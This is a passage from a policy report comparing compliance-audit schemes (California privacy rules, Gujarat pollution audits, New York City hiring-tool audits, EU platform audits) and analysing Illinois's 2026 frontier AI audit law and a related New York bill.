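The company sends the Agency only the certificate. The audit report goes to an executive directly responsible for the security programme. The company and the auditor must keep all relevant documents for at least five years. Under the July text of SB 1047, the state would have received the latest audit report along with the sworn certificate.

Keeping the reports inside companies has a security advantage. Some commenters feared that a detailed list of weaknesses would show attackers how to break in, and a state archive of thousands of such lists would be worth stealing. But without the reports, the Agency will have to use complaints, news of breaches or random checks to decide whom to investigate. If it finds a violation of the audit rules, it can act against the company under the Act without proving that anyone committed perjury.

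The Agency also agreed with a commenter who warned against relying too heavily on audits, because an audit shows a company's security only at one point in time. Other commenters asked for a full audit every three years with smaller reviews in between. The Agency said it could not allow this because the Act requires an audit every year.

### Risk assessments and the second oath

The rules also require a risk assessment before a company starts certain activities, such as selling personal information or processing sensitive data. The company must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to them, the company and the public. Someone with a say in whether the activity goes ahead must review and approve the assessment, and the company must record that person's name. The company must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.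 For activities that began before 2026 and are still going on, the first assessment is due by the end of 2027.

The company assesses its own activities. It may consult outsiders, but no auditor has to check these risk assessments. By 1 April 2028, an executive must report how many assessments the company carried out or updated in 2026 and 2027, which activities they covered, and which categories of personal information they involved. The executive must also attest that the company conducted the assessments and confirm, under penalty of perjury, that the details filed about them are accurate.

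Here too, the oath mostly concerns whether the work took place. An executive could truthfully report 12 assessments even if all 12 were superficial, provided they met the rules' basic requirements. The first draft would have required her to certify that she had reviewed, understood and approved every assessment, and to send the Agency shortened versions, but the Agency dropped both requirements. The Agency or the Attorney General can still demand the full reports at any time, and the company then has 30 days to supply them. The cybersecurity audit rules contain no equivalent clause.

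### The Agency's cost estimates

The California Privacy Protection Agency expects the full set of rules, including some changes to older privacy rules, to cost businesses about $4.8 billion over ten years. Cybersecurity audits account for $3.4 billion of this and risk assessments for $621 million. A typical business would pay between $6,058 and $63,133 at first, then $19,750 in ongoing costs.

The Agency had put the total at $9.7 billion before it revised the rules in May 2025. Some of the saving is real, because the Agency removed requirements and estimated that an audit would take 25 per cent fewer hours. But it also cut the estimated hours by 30 per cent for every company, on the new assumption that all of them should already be using a recognised security framework because the law requires reasonable security. Companies that have neglected their security will probably pay more than the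 estimate suggests.

The estimated benefits are much harder to believe. The Agency predicts that the rules will save businesses $282 billion over ten years by reducing cybercrime. That estimate rose from $186 billion after the Agency made the audits less demanding and delayed many of them. It explained that the reduction in crime would accumulate once all companies were complying, but that was also true of the stricter version. No company has yet had to complete an audit under the rules, so neither figure can be checked against results.

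### Where the rules reach AI

The rules cover AI mainly when a company uses it to make important decisions about people without human involvement, such as decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare. The Agency calls AI used this way automated decision-making technology. In one of the Agency's examples, a company that films job interviews and lets emotion-recognition software choose whom to hire must first complete a risk assessment. From 1 January 2027, companies that use such technology must also notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

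If a recruiter understands the software's output, reviews it with the other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it, the software does not count as automated decision-making technology. The company might still need a risk assessment, because another clause covers software that infers job applicants' abilities or behaviour from systematic observation. The Agency estimates that 5,233 firms, about a tenth of the businesses it considered, will have to follow the rules on automated decisions.

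A company must also conduct a risk assessment if it intends to use personal information to train a system that makes these important decisions, or one that recognises faces or emotions. An earlier draft also covered generative models and deepfakes, but the Agency removed those clauses along with every use of the term "artificial intelligence". A developer of general-purpose models may still fall under the rule, because "intends to use" includes permitting others to use the technology for these purposes. If the developer's terms allow customers to reject job applicants automatically, it may need to assess the privacy risks of its training data.

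The largest frontier developers will probably need cybersecurity audits too, since a popular chatbot easily collects data on 250,000 Californians. The audit would examine how well the company protects that data, including users' conversations. Since 2025, the Act has also recognised that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it, so an auditor could arguably examine the security of model weights. That review would cover whether someone who stole the model could extract people's private details from it, but not whether they could use it to build a weapon.

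Neither the audits nor the risk assessments cover catastrophic risk. An executive at the hypothetical developer with the fixed set of biology questions could truthfully file both sworn statements for a year when nobody asked any model those questions.

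## Audit schemes with measured results: Gujarat, New York City and the European Union

Under California's privacy rules, a company officer must swear that the company did not try to influence its auditor. The officer could truthfully swear this even if the company chose an auditor known to be lenient. In most mandatory audits, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to overlook problems, even if the company never asks. When American lawmakers created a public board to inspect financial auditors' work, they still let companies choose and pay their auditors.

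Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They had just tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since then, New York City has introduced yearly audits of hiring software, and the European Union has introduced yearly audits of online platforms. Both let companies choose their auditors.

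### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. As safeguards, the Board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

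Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The researchers and the Board studied all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for new audit rules in 2009 and 2010, and the others continued as before.

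| | Existing rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

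The repeat measurements, called back-checks, usually took place within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the existing rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the existing rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that only 41 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings.

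Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported higher pollution at factories under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories accounted for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

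Honest audits hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits, because the factories that cut their pollution were mostly those far above the limits. The Board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For factories less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. For the same reason, an AI audit might have little effect under a law like the enrolled version of SB 1047, which set no civil penalty for most breaches until they caused harm or an imminent risk.

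### What the experiment can separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They thought 473 factories were too few to test each part separately, and that some parts would not work alone. For example, if a regulator raised auditors' fees without checking their readings, auditors could keep the extra money and continue to invent numbers. If it checked readings but let factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

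Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year later. At the start of 2010, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign it randomly, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

Gujarat already had certification and compulsory rotation before the experiment, but they were not enough to stop auditors from filing false reports on a large scale.

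In 2015 the Board extended the reform to the whole state. Its software now assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's 2025 national audit rules also use random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). The experiment covered only two years, and the researchers warned that the effect might fade if, for instance, back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

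Random assignment would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If there were five frontier developers and three qualified auditors, one of which had helped a developer write its safety framework, a random draw would have few acceptable outcomes. Duflo and colleagues also suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor surely would. A regulator could still take the choice away from developers without a lottery, by choosing each developer's auditor for several years and paying the auditor from a fee charged to all developers.

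Back-checks might work even better for AI than for factories, at least where the auditor measures something. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. If the hypothetical developer's auditor reports that a model scored 45 per cent on the biology questions, just under the 50 per cent limit, a second laboratory can ask the saved copy the same questions months later. A score of 62 per cent would give the regulator good reason to investigate the auditor. However, the second laboratory would need access to a possibly dangerous model, and repeating the test would not show whether the developer chose good questions.

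### Hiring software in New York City

Gujarat's reform did not make more factories file reports. In both groups, about three in ten submitted no audit in a given year, usually claiming that the rules did not cover them. This became the main problem in New York City.

New York City's Local Law 144, which officials began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, their selection rates are 30 and 22.5 per cent, and the women's "impact ratio" is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence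 of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They found reports for 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City.

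These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose a shop and a bank use identical software to score applicants. The shop interviews whoever scores highest, so it needs an audit. The bank counts the score for 30 per cent of its decision and a recruiter's opinion for 40 per cent, so it doesn't need one. Outsiders can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

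The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The employer may not use such software at all, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may have hidden an audit it was supposed to publish. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, so the law may have had effects that a count of reports would miss.

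Employers also have a reason to decide that they aren't covered. A published audit with a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year according to *Null Compliance*. Losing a discrimination case could cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the Cornell team found were below 0.8.

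In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined a larger set of 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This less favourable result is compatible with the Cornell one, since a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. The researchers found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies.

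The audits were often poor. Auditors may use invented test data if an employer has too little real data, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats real people. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. That is impossible under the city's definition, which compares every group with the most successful one. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" various standards even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

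### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints from the public. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

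The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about auditors' independence and methods. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office. This comparison probably understates the problem, because all 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could reveal an employer that wrongly decided it didn't need one.

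Sources disagree about whether the department could have looked for such employers. *Null Compliance* states that Local Law 144 gives it no power to investigate proactively. But Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement allowed. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that many employers were breaking the law.

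New York City's experience supports defining who needs an audit by facts that an outsider can check, and requiring companies to send the report to the regulator as well as publish it. The thresholds for computing power and revenue in frontier AI laws already leave much less room for argument than New York City's test, which depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. So few companies are near those thresholds that a regulator could ask each one whether it is covered.

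The same problem could arise under a developer's safety framework, though. If the framework requires biology tests only for models with "significant new capabilities", the developer can decide that a new model has none and skip the test without breaking its own rules. Unlike a New York employer that decides it isn't covered, the developer would still be audited, so a law could require the auditor to review every decision to leave a model untested.

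### Online platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a yearly independent audit of each platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company hires the auditor and must publish the report. The European Commission, which supervises these companies, called the audits "an important tool in the supervision" of their compliance.

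The auditor can give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. If the opinion is anything less than positive, the auditor recommends changes and a timetable, and the company must publish its response. An auditor who feels unable to reach a conclusion issues a "disclaimer of opinion".

Companies published the first DSA audit reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Eighteen of the 19 platforms received negative overall reports, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. In the second round, at the end of 2025, the audit duty covered 23 platforms, and 19 received negative opinions (Gjorgjiev, 2026).

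The results look much better when counted duty by duty, because a platform can pass most of its duties and still receive a negative report overall. KPMG (2026), which sells these audits, found that positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The remaining opinions in both rounds were positive with comments, so KPMG apparently left disclaimers out of the count. The platforms may have improved, or the auditors may have become more lenient. Back-checks could distinguish between these explanations in Gujarat, but the EU figures can't.

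Holznagel read most of the first reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and found that auditors had avoided the hardest questions. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the Act uses a vague word, EY often quoted Meta's own definition and checked Facebook against that. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year and the penalty at a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel thought this generous to offenders, but found no case in which EY called any of Meta's definitions inadequate.

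The auditors were also reluctant to judge the recommendation algorithms that decide what users see. EY checked that YouTube's documents and code matched its public description of the main factors in its algorithm, but stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, such as threats to public health or elections. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for this, without judging whether the platform had found the right risks.

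Even so, the reports had some value. EY published Facebook's definition of "frequently", which outsiders could not easily have known or criticised before. An audit of a frontier developer could similarly reveal what the company means by "appropriate testing".

### The auditor that X replaced

Auditors often issued disclaimers on provisions that the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised them to give no conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence that the auditor had not seen. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook. Holznagel found nothing in the Act that allows auditors to skip these provisions, and pointed out that EY had acknowledged Meta's full cooperation. The auditors may also have feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

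FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, ignored the industry group's advice. The Commission had opened an investigation of X in December 2023, but FTI still judged the duties in question. It was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative opinion on how a platform managed risks to society. FTI found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm affected those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might disagree with them.

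X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. In the second round, BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating. Albert suspects that X chose BDO because X could expect this. X's motive is hard to prove, and of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. But nothing in the Act prevented X from dropping a critical auditor, and other auditors could learn from FTI's experience.

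The Commission seems to have made little use of the audits. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, based on its own findings from an investigation opened before any audit report appeared. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the rules on managing risks to society, where FTI's negative opinions would have been most relevant. It also had not formally told auditors whether they could keep issuing disclaimers.

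Of the three schemes, the EU's most resembles what frontier AI audits are likely to become, with a few rich companies, complicated systems and duties that experts interpret differently. The results suggest that auditors whom a company chooses and pays will report breaches of clear rules. KPMG found that rules on content moderation produced the most negative opinions in the second round. The same auditors are much more cautious about deciding what a vague rule means. EU auditors could at least have compared a platform's definitions with the Act, but an AI auditor checking whether a developer followed its own framework may have no standard other than that framework.

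Lawmakers could reduce the other problems fairly easily. They could appoint auditors for a fixed term of several years and let a developer dismiss one early only with the regulator's consent. They could also require auditors to reach a conclusion on every duty, including those under investigation, unless the developer withheld evidence. Such rules would be harder to enforce if there were very few auditors. If two of only three qualified firms refused to judge whether a developer's tests were adequate, a regulator that barred both would have one auditor left for the whole industry.

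## Illinois's 2026 law: annual audits without a sworn certificate

Under Illinois's new law, frontier developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as online platforms do in the EU. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Senator Mary Edly-Allen had proposed the AI text on 11 May as an amendment to an older bill. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 six days later.

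*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Act as the third state law built on the same template, after California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A large developer's duties are therefore mostly the same as in California, and the most important addition is the annual audit.

### Which companies need an audit, and when

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a large frontier developer using the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53. These companies need a yearly audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. For example, a company that has trained a large enough model and first earns more than $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, because the law counts the previous year's revenue. Its audit duty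 would begin on 1 April 2029.

Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework and the audit requirement both start on 1 January 2028. An auditor hired that day would have no record of compliance with Illinois's framework rule to examine, though large developers already need a framework under California law. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

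The auditor examines compliance with one section of the Act. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of in-house risk, redactions and a ban on false statements. It does not cover whistleblower protections or the duty to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An auditor who learned that a company had hidden an incident from the state might therefore not have to report it. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor might still learn some of the same facts by examining it.

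### Choosing the auditor

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Read literally, this requirement would allow an accounting firm with such experts on staff to qualify even if it assigned none of them to the audit. But the report must list everyone who took part, so a reader could notice if none of the experts did.

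Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or one that earns a bonus for a clean report. They do not clearly prevent an auditor from selling the developer other services, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest".

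The Act also doesn't limit how long an auditor may keep a client, or stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor, as X did in the EU. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor still wants next year's contract. A time limit might not have been enough, since compulsory rotation didn't stop auditors in Gujarat from filing false reports.

### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or forbidding the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them.

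Such rules make sense because a file of successful attempts to get weapons instructions from a model, or a description of how its weights are protected, would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes, and nobody else can easily check the audit later. The public board that oversees American financial auditors does so largely by reading their working papers. Illinois has no equivalent body for AI auditors, and the Act does not require them to keep any papers.

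Like SB 1047, the Act mentions materials but not access to models or interviews with staff, and it does not require the auditor to run any tests. It also does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary if the developer and the auditor disagree. The auditor's main protection is that the report must describe the information reviewed, so an auditor who asked for the raw test logs and got only a summary could record that.

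### The seven items in the report

The report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for each and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real power;
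- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The original text of 11 May, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), had only four items. It required the auditor to report any breach it identified, whereas the Act requires only material deviations to be reported, but it did not require the auditor to disclose methods, staff or conflicts of interest. Readers of audit reports under the final version may therefore learn about fewer breaches, but they can better judge how thorough the audit was.

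The hypothetical developer never put its biology questions to the third of its four models, and the auditor would probably treat the missing test as a material deviation. If staff had run the test but filed the result two days late, the auditor could leave that out of the report. Even with the test missing, the auditor could conclude that the company had substantially complied overall, since it tested three of the four models. The reason given for the deviation might be the most useful part of the report. If staff skipped the test because they thought the model too weak to be dangerous, readers would learn that the company makes exceptions its framework doesn't mention.

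A framework that promises only "appropriate testing" would be much harder to audit. SB 1047 required developers to write their protocols clearly enough for an outsider to check, but Illinois's SB 315 has no such rule. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require the auditor to list every passage too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. An auditor under SB 315 could recommend clearer wording but doesn't have to look for unclear passages.

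### What the state receives

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions", along with a high-level summary of the findings. It must send the redacted version to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. Both can also request access to the report, but the developer may make the same kinds of redactions as in the public version, so on a plain reading a request would add little to the copy they already have.

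The first draft was much stricter about redactions, allowing them in the state's copy only where federal law required them. The Illinois General Assembly replaced that rule with the present one in its amended text of 19 May. The Act still exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some. The Attorney General could presumably demand an unredacted report in a lawsuit, but he would need grounds to sue before he had read it.

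The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. The next year's auditor can also check the redactions, because the rule on them is in the section that auditors examine. For example, an auditor in 2029 could compare the full 2028 report with the published one and object if the developer had blacked out an embarrassing finding as a trade secret.

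State officials must review reports of safety incidents, but the Act does not require anyone to review the audits. Starting in 2029, the agency must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that includes whatever it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Large developers must share the cost of administering the Act, so the agency can afford some staff.

### No certificate, and no penalty for the auditor

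The Act does not require any executive to certify that the company complied. Only the lead auditor must sign for the results. Adams, the invented officer, knows that nobody tested the third model. The July text of SB 1047 would have forced her to choose between admitting this and committing perjury. In Illinois she could wait to see whether the auditor noticed. If the state found out, the company could owe a penalty under the Act, but Adams would not.

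Executives might not be able to claim ignorance of violations. Illinois requires large developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report violations anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. SB 1047 had a similar channel. The Illinois reports could show what executives knew, but the law doesn't require executives to make a sworn statement that the reports could contradict.

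Starting in 2027, the Act requires each large developer to file a yearly statement, but only of basic facts such as its addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can owe $1,000 a day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a rival bill that would shield some developers from liability for disasters, comes slightly closer to requiring a compliance certificate. A developer could qualify for the shield partly by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, and would have to certify to the Attorney General that the agreement exists. The bill doesn't require an oath or specify who signs.

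The Act also penalizes only developers, whereas SB 1047 included penalties for auditors. An auditor who knowingly signs a false report faces no penalty under the Act. Illinois has no accreditation scheme either, so the state cannot stop that auditor from working for another developer the next year. The auditor might still face a fraud claim under other laws, which the Act leaves in place.

### False statements and good faith

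Instead of requiring a certificate, Illinois bans materially false or misleading statements, in a provision that closely follows California's SB 53. The ban covers statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk, and statements by large frontier developers about following their own frameworks. As in California, the law excuses a false statement only if it was reasonable and the company made it in good faith.

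Suppose the chief executive of the hypothetical developer announces that staff tested every model released that year. If she made this up, she did not act in good faith. If she believed it but never asked anyone, she acted in good faith, but her statement was probably not reasonable. If she asked the head of testing and saw a convincing forged log, the exception probably protects the company. Perjury law would cover the first case, and the second only if she realised she didn't know. The Act does not specify whether the company must prove its statement was reasonable or the state must prove it wasn't.

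Once an audit report lists the missing test, the chief executive can't repeat her claim and call it reasonable. A clean report would help her, unless the company had misled the auditor. The ban also appears to cover a false answer to an auditor's question about the tests, because it isn't limited to public statements.

The Act requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The company therefore has to make some claim about its compliance whenever it releases a model, and can't avoid the ban on false statements by saying nothing. These reports serve part of the purpose of a certificate, although no named executive is accountable for them.

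The earliest versions of SB 53 did not include the exception. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of 16 July, describes a ban with no such clause. Legislators had added it by September, as one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. There is a good case for the exception, because many statements about catastrophic risk are forecasts, and a company that could be penalized for an honest forecast that turned out wrong would have a reason to publish as little as possible.

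Illinois's ban on misleading statements has two gaps. It does not cover material omissions, whereas the state's child protection bill would prohibit both. The ban also applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones, so the Act sets no penalty for a developer with $400 million in revenue that lies about the dangers of its model.

### What $3 million means to a developer

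A large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalties cover false statements, missing audits, missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. Unlike the enrolled version of SB 1047, the Act does not require harm or an imminent risk of harm.

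A $3 million penalty is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in just over $500 million a year. A much larger developer, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, would take in $3 million in about 23 minutes and the $1 million penalty for a first violation in about eight.

The Act does not specify how to count violations, so the total could grow if a court counted them separately. A developer that broke its framework for ten models might then owe $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine, or $28 million in all. The larger company in the example would still earn that in less than four hours. The Act also doesn't mention injunctions, so the Attorney General might need another law to stop a release. If releasing a model a month early would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, a company would not wait for a test because of the penalty alone.

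Publicity may deter companies more. Each large developer must publish its auditor's findings under its own name, and customers such as banks and hospitals may ask about them before signing a contract. A missing report would also be easy to notice, because the state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed their yearly disclosure, and a journalist could check that list against the companies' websites. Once the first audits have had time to finish, outsiders could usually tell whether a developer without a published audit had broken the law, which they could not do for employers in New York City.

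Lawsuits are another possible deterrent. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation, but it preserves their rights under other laws. If a model helped someone carry out an attack, the victims' lawyers might use a published audit to show that the developer had known about a gap in its testing. As under California's cybersecurity rules, this gives a company a reason both to fix problems and to want a vague report. Apart from its limits on pay and financial interests, Illinois has no rule against trying to influence the auditor.

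### How the audit clause fared in California and New York

California considered a similar duty a year earlier. In July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee amended SB 53 to require annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee drew on advice from an expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The audits would have started in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

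California's audit clause lasted less than two months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of 11 September, listed the removal of the audits first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty. Illinois copied the higher threshold and the $1 million limit for a first violation, but restored the audits, to start two years earlier than California had planned.

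Accounts of New York's RAISE Act differ on whether it includes audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the Illinois duty has no equivalent in New York or California law. A later New York bill supports this. On 29 July 2026, three weeks after Pritzker signed the Illinois Act, Assembly member Wright requested the introduction of A11636, which would add a section on "third party verification" to the RAISE Act and penalties for breaching it (New York State Assembly, 2026). Neither change would be necessary if the RAISE Act already required audits.

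The New York bill would fix several weaknesses of the Illinois Act:

| | First Illinois draft | Illinois Act | New York bill A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of audits | 2027 | 2028 | When the bill takes effect |
| Who may audit | Anyone who follows best practices | Anyone with demonstrated competence and no financial interest | Anyone without a financial stake; from 2029, only auditors the state has accredited |
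| Breaches in the report | Any the auditor identifies | Material ones | Any |
| State's copy on request | Redacted only where federal law requires | Redacted much like the public version | Unredacted |
| Who summarises the findings for the public | Nobody | The developer | The auditor |

Under A11636, the auditor would also have to assess whether the developer's redactions were lawful, where its framework needed more clarity, and, usefully, whether its statements to the public or to officials were inconsistent with the audit's findings. An Illinois auditor should in principle check for false statements, because the section under audit bans them, but the Act does not list this among the seven items.

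New York would have until July 2028 to write rules on accrediting auditors, including when to withdraw accreditation. An auditor who signed a false report could therefore lose the right to audit any developer in the state, though the bill sets no fine for signing one. The state could also bar an auditor's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave the auditor. Like Illinois, New York would not require a certificate from an executive. The bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee on the day it was introduced.

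### Whether standards and auditors exist

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Illinois legislators to remove the audits from SB 315. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), dated 26 May, argued that companies could not comply because there were no standards for auditing frontier model safety and no organization certified the auditors. NetChoice said a developer would therefore risk a penalty for failing to find "non-existent auditors". It proposed that the state first study whether the necessary standards and auditors existed or could realistically be established.

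Much of this is fair. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", accountants' term for their established rules on auditing financial statements. No comparable rules cover tests for dangerous capabilities. The Act doesn't tell any agency to write them, and it contains no exception for a developer that searches honestly and can't find a qualified auditor. Even Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, gave the best existing practice their lowest assurance level.

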